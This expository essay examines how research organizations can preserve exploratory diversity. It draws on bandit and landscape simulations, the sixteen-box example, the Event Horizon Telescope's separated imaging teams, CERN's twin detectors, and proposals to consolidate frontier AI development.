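# Designing information flow within one research organization to preserve exploratory diversity

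## Why a single research organization can settle too early

How a research organization decides who works on what and who sees which results affects how many ideas its staff try before they commit to one. Staff who share every finding immediately can quickly agree on the wrong idea. Managers and theorists have proposed arrangements to guard against this, from separate teams to reserved budgets.

Suppose a laboratory has two teams, each testing a different method for the same problem. Method A works in 50% of test runs and method B in 60%, though nobody knows this yet. Each team makes ten runs. By luck, A succeeds seven times and B four. Both teams share their results with the whole laboratory that afternoon, and by the next morning the people working on B have asked to move to A.

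The staff had good reason to switch to A, which had succeeded in seven of its ten runs, compared with four of ten for B. But ten runs each is a very small sample. Given the methods' true success rates, the worse one comes out ahead about a quarter of the time. With a hundred runs each, that would happen only about 7% of the time, but the switch stops B from getting that many. The staff keep running A, so its average drifts down from a lucky seven in ten towards its true rate of five in ten. Nobody runs B any more, so its unlucky record of four in ten is never corrected, and A still looks better.

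### The basic terms

*Exploratory diversity* is how many approaches an organization is actively testing on one problem, and how much they differ. An approach that remains only in an old slide deck, or in the private opinion of someone who now works on a different one, doesn't count, because the organization has stopped learning about it.

*Premature convergence* means settling on one approach before the evidence could show whether another is better. The choice may still turn out to be right. With different luck, the same staff would have dropped A after ten runs and been right, even though the evidence didn't justify the decision.

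A laboratory eventually has to build something, so it needs *transient diversity*, which lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2010 work. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, they argue, mainly from formal models, that any mechanism that prolongs such diversity improves the solution a group finally agrees on, though the group takes longer to agree. They make exceptions for simple problems, which can be solved by trial and error anyway, and for teams whose members have conflicting incentives, where the principle can fail.

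The models share the assumption that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better, but many laboratories can't meet it. Agreement requires a *verifier*, a test or scorer that reliably shows which solution is better. Without one, researchers may still disagree about which solution to choose, even after a long period of parallel work.

The study of organizations distinguishes *exploration*, which is trying uncertain options to learn about them, from *exploitation*, which is using the option that now looks best. March (1991), in *Exploration and exploitation*, described the choice between them as one of investment, where money can go into the search among uncertain alternatives or into the apparently best one. Exploration is at a disadvantage because its returns, March wrote, are "systematically less certain, more remote in time" and further from the people who have to act. A manager who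 moves two people from B to A may see a better number this quarter, but what the laboratory lost by the move may never show up anywhere.

In *The myopia of learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) described a general defect of learning from experience. Organizations tend to overlook distant times, distant places and failures, so they tend to overinvest in exploitation. On this account, even an organization that learns competently can settle too early, because it learns mostly from successes and from what is near at hand.

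### One employer instead of several

If the two teams work in rival companies instead and A's team publishes, B's team still reads about the seven successes, and some of its members will lose heart. But A's success doesn't oblige B's managers to do anything. They have their own money and reasons to carry on, including stubbornness and not wanting to be a late copy of a competitor.

Inside one organization, both methods draw on the same budget, so any extra person or machine given to A is unavailable to B. The same leaders decide about both, so they can end an approach across the organization in a single meeting. A change of leadership can also affect many teams at once. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the AI laboratory began a major restructuring in August 2026 after model delays and prominent departures. This isn't evidence that any line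 of research suffered.

The damage from shared tools and data is harder to notice. If two teams score their work on the same faulty test set, both will be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This is *correlated error*, a mistake that several teams share because they have common training, tools, data or assumptions. Keeping the teams apart doesn't fix it. Hiring by the same standards adds to it, because the people chosen tend to arrive with similar hunches.

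Career concerns can also lead an organization to settle too early. The person who wants another month for B may depend on the people who chose A for a promotion. At a rival company, that person would at least have different superiors to persuade.

Rival companies are not fully independent, though. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, published by Axios in August 2026, reports that the leading AI companies invest in one another, rely on the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool of researchers. The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of exploratory diversity. Ten rivals that all copy the leader may test fewer approaches than one well-run laboratory with three teams that each persist with a different approach. Still, a researcher who loses the freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach at one company can look for it at another. Top researchers told Axios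 that they care about this freedom, along with computing power and influence.

### What sharing is good for

Secrecy is still not a good default. Suppose several people in the laboratory had each tested both methods without sharing their results. Each would have had ten runs of each method and roughly a one-in-four chance of ranking them wrongly. By pooling their records, they could reach a hundred runs of each in a fraction of the time one person would need.

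Sharing also keeps the laboratory from exploring the same dead end twice. It helps people correct errors sooner, since someone on B who notices that the test server misreads a file format can warn A's team the same day. It also lets people combine results. B's way of preparing the data might repair A's main weakness, but only if someone knows about both. An organization that keeps its teams apart loses some of these benefits while they are separated, and Smaldino and colleagues state that the value of diversity depends on how much a good answer matters compared with a timely one.

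In the laboratory, the staff read an *interim result*, a finding that exists before the work is finished and could steer other people's choices. The harm came from everyone then moving to the same method, not from reading the result. A director could have let the whole staff see the numbers and still kept the second team on B until both methods had a hundred runs.

The dispute is about whether an organization must withhold information to keep its approaches diverse, or whether it can share everything and assign teams different work. The answer depends on how a team behaves once it knows it is behind. A team assigned to approach B might work on it as hard as before, even after seeing that approach A is ahead. Or it might borrow A's methods piece by piece until both teams are using the same approach, in which case only withholding the numbers would have preserved B.

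### Proposals to merge frontier AI work

The question matters in practice because several governments and research groups want to concentrate more AI development in a single organization. A *consolidated AI lab* is a single organization, national or international, that does frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day) formerly spread over several. The proposals vary a lot, and many of the projects with the grandest names wouldn't consolidate much.

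In Europe the usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Twelve countries founded it after the Second World War because none of them could rival the United States or the Soviet Union alone, according to the Science|Business viewpoint *The European Commission is playing with words*. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said she would propose a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources", as The Next Web reported in *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024). The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, developed the idea. CFG's *CERN for AI* bases its case on cost, arguing that large general-purpose models need more investment than any single European player can make. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes leaving ultimate control with the member countries and adding two independent expert boards to check that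 the work stays in line with the institution's goals.

American proposals more often invoke the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that such nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. They can mislead about structure. US officials likened the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science that President Trump launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Yet in July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 separate projects for it from more than 5,000 applications, and 342 institutions take part, according to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. This structure is close to the opposite of a merged laboratory. But the program weeds out projects on short cycles, much as venture capitalists do, and some scientists fear for long-term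 basic research. A funder can cause hundreds of institutions to converge too early even if none of them reads another's results.

*An international project to develop AGI*, from the research group Forethought, describes a far more thorough merger. It contains a draft treaty for a multinational consortium modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members would need the consortium's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations. The proposal is tentative, and its author has since become more hesitant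 about it.

That training limit makes exploratory diversity especially important here. If the leaders of an ordinary company drop a good approach, a competitor may pick it up, but if the consortium's leaders dropped one, nobody in the member countries could test it at full scale without asking the same leaders. Any remaining diversity would have to exist inside the project. The draft has the consortium contract development out to "one or more companies", and the number would matter a lot. With several contractors, the members could at least keep separate teams, while with only one, diversity would depend entirely on the arrangements within that company.

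The monopoly could also help exploration, because a developer with no rival close behind has more time to test alternatives. Forethought intends it to give the developer room to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought's earlier analysis, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), found that a single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies and could speed up the work by pooling their computing power. It would probably also be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. Forethought's best guess was that centralizing would do net harm, mainly because it concentrates power, but the group called the overall question very unclear. For diversity, a merger certainly removes the outside alternatives, but it may not provide the extra time, since leaders may still want speed for other reasons, such as competition with China.

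As of early December 2026, the most advanced joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which has funding commitments but is still a plan. Seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched it on December 2. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create one research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) that it will be a non-profit and that private partners have promised 800 million euros over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than a billion euros and the expected start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

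EFAI looks like a later form of the European Frontier AI initiative. France, Germany and the Commission were already driving that initiative in January, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported on it in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. Its early research priorities were reinforcement learning, AI agents, physical AI and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave), according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. That range is fairly broad for a new laboratory, but covering several topics doesn't guarantee rival approaches to any one of them.

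In a second scheme, the Commission opened a competition in February 2026 to fund a single project to train a frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June it chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*). Neither project would stop anyone else from training models. If EFAI settles too early, its sponsors lose money and time, but American and Chinese developers can still try what it dropped.

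In the United States the leading AI developers remain separate companies, and much of the political argument is about who should control them. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI. Opponents such as Adam Thierer reject central management altogether (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, R Street Institute, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. Such a body would leave the developers separate.

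### The arrangements, by what they change

An organization that wants to keep pursuing several approaches can change who sees results, when they see them, who must object, or who gets resources. The first two changes restrict information, but the last two can work even if all information is shared.

| What changes | Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees results | Sequestered teams | Several teams work on the same problem, and managers bar each from seeing the others' interim results. |
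| Who sees results | Compartments | A security boundary limits information to people who need it for their task, which may keep teams independent as a side effect. |
| When they see them | Delayed sharing | Teams hold back interim results until an agreed date or stage. |
| When they see them | Intermittent communication | Teams exchange findings at intervals and work alone in between. |
| When they see them | Blind analysis | Analysts fix their method before they see the answer it gives. |
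| When they see them | Independent judgment first | Each person records a view before the group discusses the matter. |
| Who must object | Assigned dissent | Someone has the job of arguing against the prevailing view, whatever that person believes. |
| Who must object | Dissent channels | A formal route carries authentic dissent, meaning argument from people who hold the opposing view, to senior staff. |
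| Who must object | Internal forecasting markets | Employees bet on outcomes, so a doubter can gain by being right. |
| Who gets resources | Protected units | A group has its own budget and some shelter from the main program. |
| Who gets resources | Quotas | Leaders reserve a share of money, staff or computing power for approaches other than the favorite. |
| Who gets resources | Random allocation | A lottery picks among proposals that meet a minimum standard. |

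Forecasting markets fit the scheme least well. They reward people who object but don't require anyone to object, and the whole staff can see from the price which approach is ahead, much as people could from the numbers on the laboratory's server.

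## What models say about restricting communication

The argument for withholding results comes mostly from computer simulations. A simulation can run the same group of simulated researchers through the same problem thousands of times, with and without full sharing. Nobody can do that with a real laboratory, though some researchers have run smaller versions of this comparison with people.

### The bandit model

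The best-known simulations use a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines that pay out at different rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. The gambler represents a researcher, and each machine represents a method. In 1998, the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modeled gamblers connected in a network, so that each could also learn from some of the others.

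Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), applied their model to science, starting with an example of four medical researchers. The researchers have an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. They learn nothing about the new treatment by working on the old one. Researchers A, B, C and D assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment being better. Each works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only C and D test the new one.

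The new treatment really is better, but C and D both get mildly disappointing results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes's rule it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two-thirds. D starts at odds of about 1.94 to 1 and would carry on after one bad result, at 1.29 to 1, but stops after two, at 0.86 to 1. Once C and D have reported to the others, the four probabilities that the new treatment is better are 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, all below 0.5. Nobody tests it again, so nobody finds out that it was better. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

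If D hadn't heard about C's result, D would have run a second round, and two good results of the same strength would have returned everyone to their starting beliefs. Withholding C's result from D helps here only because D then keeps working.

The full simulation repeats this many times with larger groups:

1. Each researcher starts with a random belief about whether the new method is better.
2. Those who put the probability above one-half try the new method, and the rest use the old one.
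3. Each sees their own results and those of the colleagues they have a link to, and updates by Bayes's rule.
4. The rounds continue until everyone has gone back to the old method, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

Zollman compared three networks. In the complete network, every researcher sees everyone's results. In the cycle, researchers are arranged in a ring and see only their two neighbors' results. The wheel is a cycle plus one person at the center who exchanges results with everybody. Across 10,000 runs at each group size, researchers in the cycle settled on the better method most often and those in the complete network least often, with the wheel in between. The order was reversed for speed, with the complete network fastest and the cycle slowest.

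Zollman then tried every possible network of up to six people, and accuracy generally fell as the number of links rose. Groups of six found the better method in roughly 80% to 90% of runs whatever their network, so the choice of network changed accuracy by at most about ten percentage points. Zollman warns against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they depend on the payoffs chosen. The wheel resembles an organization with one prominent director whose results everyone hears. It was less accurate than the cycle, but Zollman attributed this to the extra links after a statistical analysis, and found no separate harm from one person having more links than the others.

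Unlucky results influence more people in a dense network. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed method in the complete six-person network as in the most accurate sparse one. When only one person was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the sparse one to have nobody testing it in the next round.

In this model, a manager can set who sees whose results. The groups still have to reach agreement, so complete isolation is not the best setting. Four of the five most accurate networks had just enough links to stay connected, so removing any link would have split the network in two. Sparse links slow the groups on every problem but improve their accuracy only on some. When the old method is the better one, the groups always end up right, and having fewer links only delays them.

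### Stubborn researchers

In Zollman's 2010 model, researchers are uncertain about both methods, and the model tests another way to keep them from switching too soon. Each researcher starts with something like a record of imaginary past trials. In the basic version, the record holds at most four successes and four failures per method, so the first round of 1,000 real trials easily outweighs it. Zollman then allowed starting records of thousands of trials, which made the researchers slower to change their minds.

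When the researchers were very stubborn, the ranking of the networks reversed. Seven people who shared everything now did best, because none of them dropped a method after one bad round and the pooled data eventually persuaded them all. Stubborn people in a cycle did worse than open-minded people in a cycle. Limited information and stubbornness each helped separately, but together they left many more groups still divided after 10,000 rounds, because people saw too little evidence to change their minds.

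This makes it risky for a manager to isolate a team that is already convinced of its method. If the people working on method B think A is a dead end, they are the ones who most need to see A's results, and hiding those results may keep them on B long after the evidence has turned against B.

### How narrow the effect is

In Zollman's simulations the two methods are nearly equal, with success rates of 50% and 50.1% in the 2007 version. In 1,000 trials the better method produces one extra success on average, while luck alone typically moves the total by about sixteen. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each.

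The sparse network's advantage shrank quickly as the better method's success rate rose. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, it fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. It also shrank with larger groups and more data per round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, taking 20 rounds on average, while the cycle found it in 100% and took 1,977 rounds. If a round lasted a week, the cycle would take 38 years instead of five months, for a gain of less than one percentage point.

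The laboratory in the opening example, with success rates of 50% and 60% and ten runs per team, is an intermediate case. Relative to chance variation, ten runs with a ten-point gap are about as informative as 1,000 runs with a one-point gap. In the latter setting, ten researchers gained less than two points from a sparse network. But the laboratory has only two teams, and the effect is largest in small groups. An organization with a few teams that can each afford only a few expensive runs has the most reason to worry about premature convergence.

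Rosenstock and colleagues never found the sparse network doing worse in this model, so they narrowed Zollman's result without overturning it. They find it odd, though, that restricting communication cuts the flow of data where good data are scarce. They prefer to have people keep investigating both methods, or to require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone drops one. Both measures protect the weaker-looking method while still letting everyone see all the data.

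The evidence for the best-known historical example has also weakened. Zollman's 2010 work used the case of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach and supposedly led the field to drop the correct bacterial explanation for about thirty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, others couldn't replicate their findings, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Many researchers also thought ulcers had several causes, so the field wasn't simply choosing between two theories. Radomski and colleagues doubt that other clear historical examples of harm from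 too much communication will be easy to find.

### Search on a rugged landscape

In the bandit model, people go wrong because they misjudge a method, and more testing would correct them. People in landscape models can get stuck even when all their measurements are perfect.

A new data mix and a new training schedule may each lower a system's score when tried alone but raise it when used together. A researcher who changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the pair. The NK model, the standard model of such problems, represents a solution as a string of N yes-or-no choices, and K measures how much the choices depend on one another. When K is close to zero, a researcher can reach the best solution by improving each choice separately. When K is closer to half of N, the landscape of possible solutions is rugged. It has many low peaks where changing any single choice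 lowers the score, although higher peaks exist elsewhere.

In Lazer and Friedman's 2007 simulations, as Smaldino and colleagues describe them, each team member starts with a different solution, improves it in small steps and shares information with neighbors. Densely connected teams did best on simple problems, but sparsely connected teams did better on complex ones. In a dense network, members quickly adopt the best early solution and then all look for improvements close to it. Distant members of a sparse network have time to improve other solutions before they hear about that one.

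Requiring more evidence before anyone drops a method doesn't help here, because people's scores are already right. A manager can restrict who sees whose designs, or forbid copying for a time while leaving the designs visible. A manager may also be able to reduce K by dividing the system into parts with fixed interfaces, so that teams can improve each part separately. The problem is then closer to the simple kind, where dense sharing works well.

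### Slow learners and loosely linked groups

March's 1991 paper, the source of the distinction between exploration and exploitation, also models how an organization learns. As Smaldino and colleagues describe the model, the outside world consists of facts, each either 1 or −1. On each fact, every employee believes 1, believes −1 or has no opinion (0). The organization also has an official view of each fact, which shifts according to how far the employees agree, and employees gradually adopt that view. One number sets how fast employees learn from the organization, and another sets how fast the organization learns from them.

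In March's model, the organization did better when employees were slower to adopt its view. It can learn from a newcomer who is right about something it has wrong, but only until the newcomer adopts the official view. A manager can slow that adoption without hiding any results, by changing training, house style and how soon a new researcher has to work on the favored program.

Fang, Lee and Schilling developed this kind of model further in 2010 by dividing the organization into semi-isolated subgroups with a few links between them. The subgroups preserve different beliefs and the links let good ones spread, but too many links make the subgroups behave like a single group. A manager can set the size of the groups and how many people work across two of them.

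### Copying and collaborating

Simulation studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether dense networks help or hurt, even on complex problems. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) traces much of the conflict to what people in a model use their connections for. In many models, they can only copy a colleague who is doing better. Akçakır and colleagues found that groups limited to copying often did worse than the same people working independently. They therefore added collaboration, in which two people combine their perspectives to find solutions that neither would have reached alone.

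Networks that slowed the spread of information did better when people mainly copied each other, while highly connected networks did better when people mainly collaborated. Groups in highly connected networks could also get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

A manager might therefore let teams A and B help each other with data problems in the first month, but bar anyone from switching methods until an agreed date. Keeping help separate from switching is hard, because someone from team B who spends a week fixing team A's data will probably learn that A is ahead. But in a model where only switching does damage, there is no reason to ban the help.

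### The sixteen boxes

*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) gives an example that separates what people know from what they do. Eight people are looking for a prize in one of sixteen boxes. Each person gets a private clue naming one box. The clue is right with probability 0.20, and otherwise it names one of the fifteen wrong boxes at random. Each person may open one box, and the group succeeds if anyone finds the prize.

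If everyone follows their own clue, the group fails only when all eight clues are wrong. The chance of that is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, so the group succeeds 83.2% of the time. If they instead pool their clues and all open the box that looks most likely, each person is right 38.3% of the time, nearly twice as often as with a single clue. But because they all open the same box, the group's chance of success is also 38.3%.

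| Arrangement | Clues used | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance of finding the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person follows their own clue | Own clue only | 6.2 | 83.2% |
| Everyone opens the likeliest box | All, pooled | 1 | 38.3% |
| A coordinator assigns the eight likeliest boxes, one each | All, pooled | 8 | 85.9% |
| A coordinator assigns eight boxes at random, one each | None | 8 | 50.0% |
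| Each person chooses freely, and those who find the prize split it | All, pooled | 2.7 | 59.9% |

With the same pooled clues, the group does worse than with private clues if all eight people open the same box, and slightly better if they open eight different boxes. Opening eight different boxes picked without any clues also succeeds more often than having everyone open the box the pooled clues recommend. When all eight people follow their own clues, the success rate is 83.2%. It falls to 79.1% if one of them follows the pooled recommendation instead, and keeps falling with each further person who does so.

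Nakajima also shows that when evidence about the leading candidate is abundant, the consensus is almost always right and duplication causes little loss. The loss is large when clues are few and weak, which Nakajima takes to be the situation in frontier science.

### Assigning work instead of withholding results

On these figures, an organization can stay diverse without withholding information by assigning different work, which does slightly better than private search (85.9% against 83.2%). But private search needs no coordinator, and a coordinator has to assign boxes that look bad.

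Nakajima's results for smaller numbers of boxes show how much a coordinator loses by funding too few. The likeliest box has a 38.3% chance of holding the prize. Searching the second adds 14.4 percentage points to the chance of finding it, the fourth adds 6.6 and the eighth only 2.3. A coordinator who funds four different boxes and sends the other four people to the favorite has a 67.1% chance of success. Funding six different boxes raises this to 79.4%, which is still worse than if the searchers had never talked to each other, and funding seven raises it to 83.6%, which is better. A director who pools all the information and then funds only the top few options loses the diversity that secrecy would have provided and doesn't replace enough of it.

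The bandit simulations also suggest that token efforts are not enough. In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, which Rosenstock and colleagues reran, each researcher spends a fixed share of rounds on the option that looks worse. The sparse network earned more on average than the complete one when that share was 5%, but less when it was 35%. These differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognize, so 35% isn't a target. But a director who wants everyone to see everything probably has to reserve a good deal more than 5% of the work for unpopular options.

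Assignment has its clearest advantage over private search when people's clues aren't independent. In Nakajima's model, each searcher repeats a single common clue with some probability, which is a simple form of correlated error. At a probability of 50%, private search succeeds 65.5% of the time and assignment 76.8%. At 95%, the figures are 26.2% and 59.8%. A coordinator can send people to different boxes even if they all arrived with the same idea. But the coordinator has to allow for copying, because people who agree may be repeating the same source. When each searcher has a 40% chance of copying, a box named by two people can be more likely to be the right one than a box named by six.

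Individual rewards can discourage this coordination. A person in the coordinated group has an average chance of 10.7% of finding the prize, compared with 38.3% for someone who joins the consensus. If the organization promotes people for being right, everyone will want to open the likeliest box. Splitting the prize among those who find it spreads people out somewhat, but as the table shows, they still crowd into the likeliest boxes. Nakajima's alternative is to pay only a person who finds the prize alone. Then, in any stable arrangement where each person settles on one box, the eight people choose the eight likeliest boxes, one each. The scheme would be hard to run in a real organization, where people argue about who found what and can make private deals.

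The box model also leaves out some things that would matter to a director. A second team working on the same method may succeed where the first one failed, so some duplication is worthwhile, but in the model a second person who opens the same box adds nothing. The model also assumes that laboratories can verify results perfectly, because opening a box settles the question at once. Finally, the simulated searchers always open the box they are given, while a real team that knows it has the eighth-ranked option may drift towards the favorite.

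## Separate teams on the same problem

An organization can stop a trailing team from copying the leader by sequestering its teams, so that they don't discuss the work or see each other's interim results. All the teams get the same question and data, so any difference between their answers has to come from the people or their methods. They submit their answers on a date set in advance, because a team that can choose when to submit can keep adjusting its answer until it looks respectable. The organization also decides how it will combine the answers before anyone sees them. It might average them, pick the one that scores best on a test, or report only what every team found. If it decides later, a director can choose the answer everyone expected and disregard the others.

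Governments have kept rival weapons laboratories and satellite programs apart in roughly this way, but an astronomy collaboration has published a much fuller account of how it separated its own teams.

### Four teams and one black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) links radio telescopes on several continents into one instrument almost as wide as the Earth. In April 2017 its astronomers observed M87\*, the black hole at the center of the galaxy M87. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2024) compares the instrument's resolution to seeing an orange on the Moon. But a handful of telescopes can record only scattered pieces of the information in an image. Infinitely many images fit the same data, so whoever makes the image has to fill the gaps with assumptions.

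The astronomers also expected to see a bright ring around a dark center, because simulations had shown one since the 1970s. Someone who expects a ring can adjust the settings until one appears and then stop. In *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) warned of "collective confirmation bias" and described dividing its image-makers into four teams to reduce the risk.

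The teams could not discuss their images, or even the quality of the data, such as which telescope might have recorded badly. If one team had warned the others about a bad telescope, all four might have thrown out the same measurements, and their images could have matched for that reason alone. Within a team, people could process the data however they liked.

Teams 1 and 2 mostly used regularized maximum likelihood (RML), a newer family of methods. RML software searches for an image that fits the data and also has some preferred property, such as smoothness. Teams 3 and 4 mostly used CLEAN, the standard method in radio astronomy, which builds up an image from points of light by repeatedly subtracting the brightest spot. Doboszewski and Elder write that the teams happened to divide evenly between the two. This was lucky, because having two teams on each method let the collaboration tell whether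 a disagreement came from the methods or from the people using them.

The teams worked for seven weeks on an early release of the data from one day, April 11. They then submitted their images to a website that scored how similar the images were without displaying them. Once the scores looked consistent, the whole group compared the images. All four showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across (a microarcsecond is one 3.6-billionth of a degree), brighter in the south. The ring's thickness, its brightness and the way light was spread around it varied a lot. Some of this variation came from different assumptions about the total amount of light, which was more than twice as high in Team 1's image as in any other.

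The teams were not completely separated. Ochigame, Skulberg and van Dongen (2026) point out in *Coloring Black Holes* that each team could see a score for how similar its images were to the other teams' images, and could change its analysis as often as it wished. A team with a low score would have learned that its images differed from the rest. The group also looked at the images only after its members were convinced that the images were similar. Comparing them on a fixed date, whatever the scores, is a stricter test, because a group that waits for agreement may never see a disagreement. According to the collaboration's own account, however, the teams submitted images only after the seven weeks, which would have limited how much they could use the scores.

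In the next stage, the collaboration ended the teams' separation and compared three software packages, one using CLEAN and two using RML. It tried thousands of combinations of settings on artificial data made from known shapes, including a ring, a crescent, a disk and a pair of blobs. For one package, 1,572 of 37,500 combinations did well enough. The collaboration then applied each package's best settings to the real data, blurred the three resulting images to the same resolution and averaged them, which emphasizes what they have in common.

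The ring appeared again, although everyone could now see everyone else's work. The collaboration kept different methods in use without secrecy by running three packages side by side. The earlier secrecy was instead meant to reduce the chance that the teams agreed because they had influenced each other. But nobody also ran four teams that were free to talk, so we can't tell from this case whether such teams would have done worse.

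### Five teams and a less certain answer

The collaboration used a similar procedure for Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the center of the Milky Way. It is harder to image because its brightness can change within minutes and gas between it and the Earth distorts the signal. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results III* (2022) describes five teams. Two used mainly RML, two used mainly CLEAN, and one used a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable different images are.

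The organizers no longer tried to hide known problems in the data, because members of every team had already learned of them from earlier work. They also accepted three images from each team, because the teams said as the deadline approached that they would not be comfortable submitting only one.

Most of the submissions had features about 50 microarcseconds apart, but some had no clear ring. Team 1 submitted two rings whose orientations differed by about 100 degrees, and a third reconstruction with no ring. The images without a ring fit the data about as well as those with one. After much more testing, the collaboration concluded that the evidence for a ring was compelling, though a small group of its later reconstructions still lacked one.

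If each team had submitted only one image, Team 1 could not have shown its uncertainty, and the five teams might have seemed to agree more than the data justified. A manager who has already set up separate teams can ask each for its second and third choices with almost no extra work.

### What their agreement proves

Doboszewski and Elder think the agreement on M87\* is good evidence for the ring, but they describe separating the teams as mainly a social safeguard. It protects against one person's expectations spreading to everyone else. It does less if members of different teams had the same education and similar careers, since they may make the same choices without talking. They also mention that trained astronomers could see signs of a ring in the measurements before making any image, so separating the teams could not have stopped them from expecting one.

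All four teams also used the same data, so any false signal introduced by the telescopes would have reached every team. The collaboration had no second instrument with the same resolution, so it could vary only the people and the analysis.

The philosopher Galina Weinstein has objected that agreement among several methods proves little if none of them is the right one, since some untried method might show no ring. Doboszewski and Elder reply that an imaging method is more like an instrument than a theory of black holes that has to be true or false, and it can be tested on things whose appearance is known. The EHT's methods had produced recognizable images of many different objects from artificial data, including a snowman. If M87\* had looked very different from a ring, they would probably have shown it.

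I find no such reassurance in the general case.

In *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues note that agreement between methods guarantees a correct answer only if one of the methods is already known to be correct. Their example is computer simulations of dark matter, which agree that it is sharply concentrated at the centers of galaxies. Observations conflict with this, and the simulations may agree only because they share a numerical error.

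Galison and colleagues also point out that a collaboration reporting only what all its methods show is unlikely to announce something false, but may leave out something real that only one method can detect. This is a serious drawback for an organization trying to preserve exploratory diversity, because the most interesting result may be one that only one team found, and averaging the teams' answers will blur it.

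### Two detectors in one laboratory

CERN went further than the EHT by duplicating the instrument. Its Large Hadron Collider has two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which differ in design. Separate collaborations run them, each with its own data, analysis and internal review. While both were searching for the Higgs boson, their members were not supposed to share unpublished results with each other. Ochigame and colleagues note that some information passes between the collaborations in practice. They also distinguish this rule from what particle physicists call blind analysis, which hides the answer from the analysts until they have fixed their method.

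On July 4, 2012, ATLAS and CMS both announced a new particle at the same CERN seminar. ATLAS put the particle's mass at about 126 GeV and CMS at about 125, a difference well within measurement error. They later pooled their data for a joint measurement. Doboszewski and Elder consider this kind of agreement arguably stronger than the EHT's, because the two groups had different detectors as well as different analysts. But both groups used collisions from the same accelerator and relied on much the same theory to predict what a Higgs boson would look like.

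Separate detectors can also agree by chance. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS each reported a slight excess of photon pairs at around 750 GeV, and many theorists took the coincidence as a hint of another new particle. By August 2016 both had collected more data, and the excess had disappeared.

### When duplicate work pays

Building a second detector to check results is very expensive. In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson worked out when parallel development is worth its cost. Nobody knows at the start of a project which design will be best, and early estimates are poor, so a manager can start several designs, develop them until their prospects are clearer, and then continue with only the best one.

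Suppose that each design will cost $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and that engineers will know its true cost after a first stage. If the costs follow a bell curve and are unrelated, a manager who starts two designs and finishes the cheaper one can expect it to cost about $89 million. The second team is therefore worth having if its first stage costs less than about $11 million. A third team would lower the expected cost by about another $6 million, and a fourth by about another $4 million.

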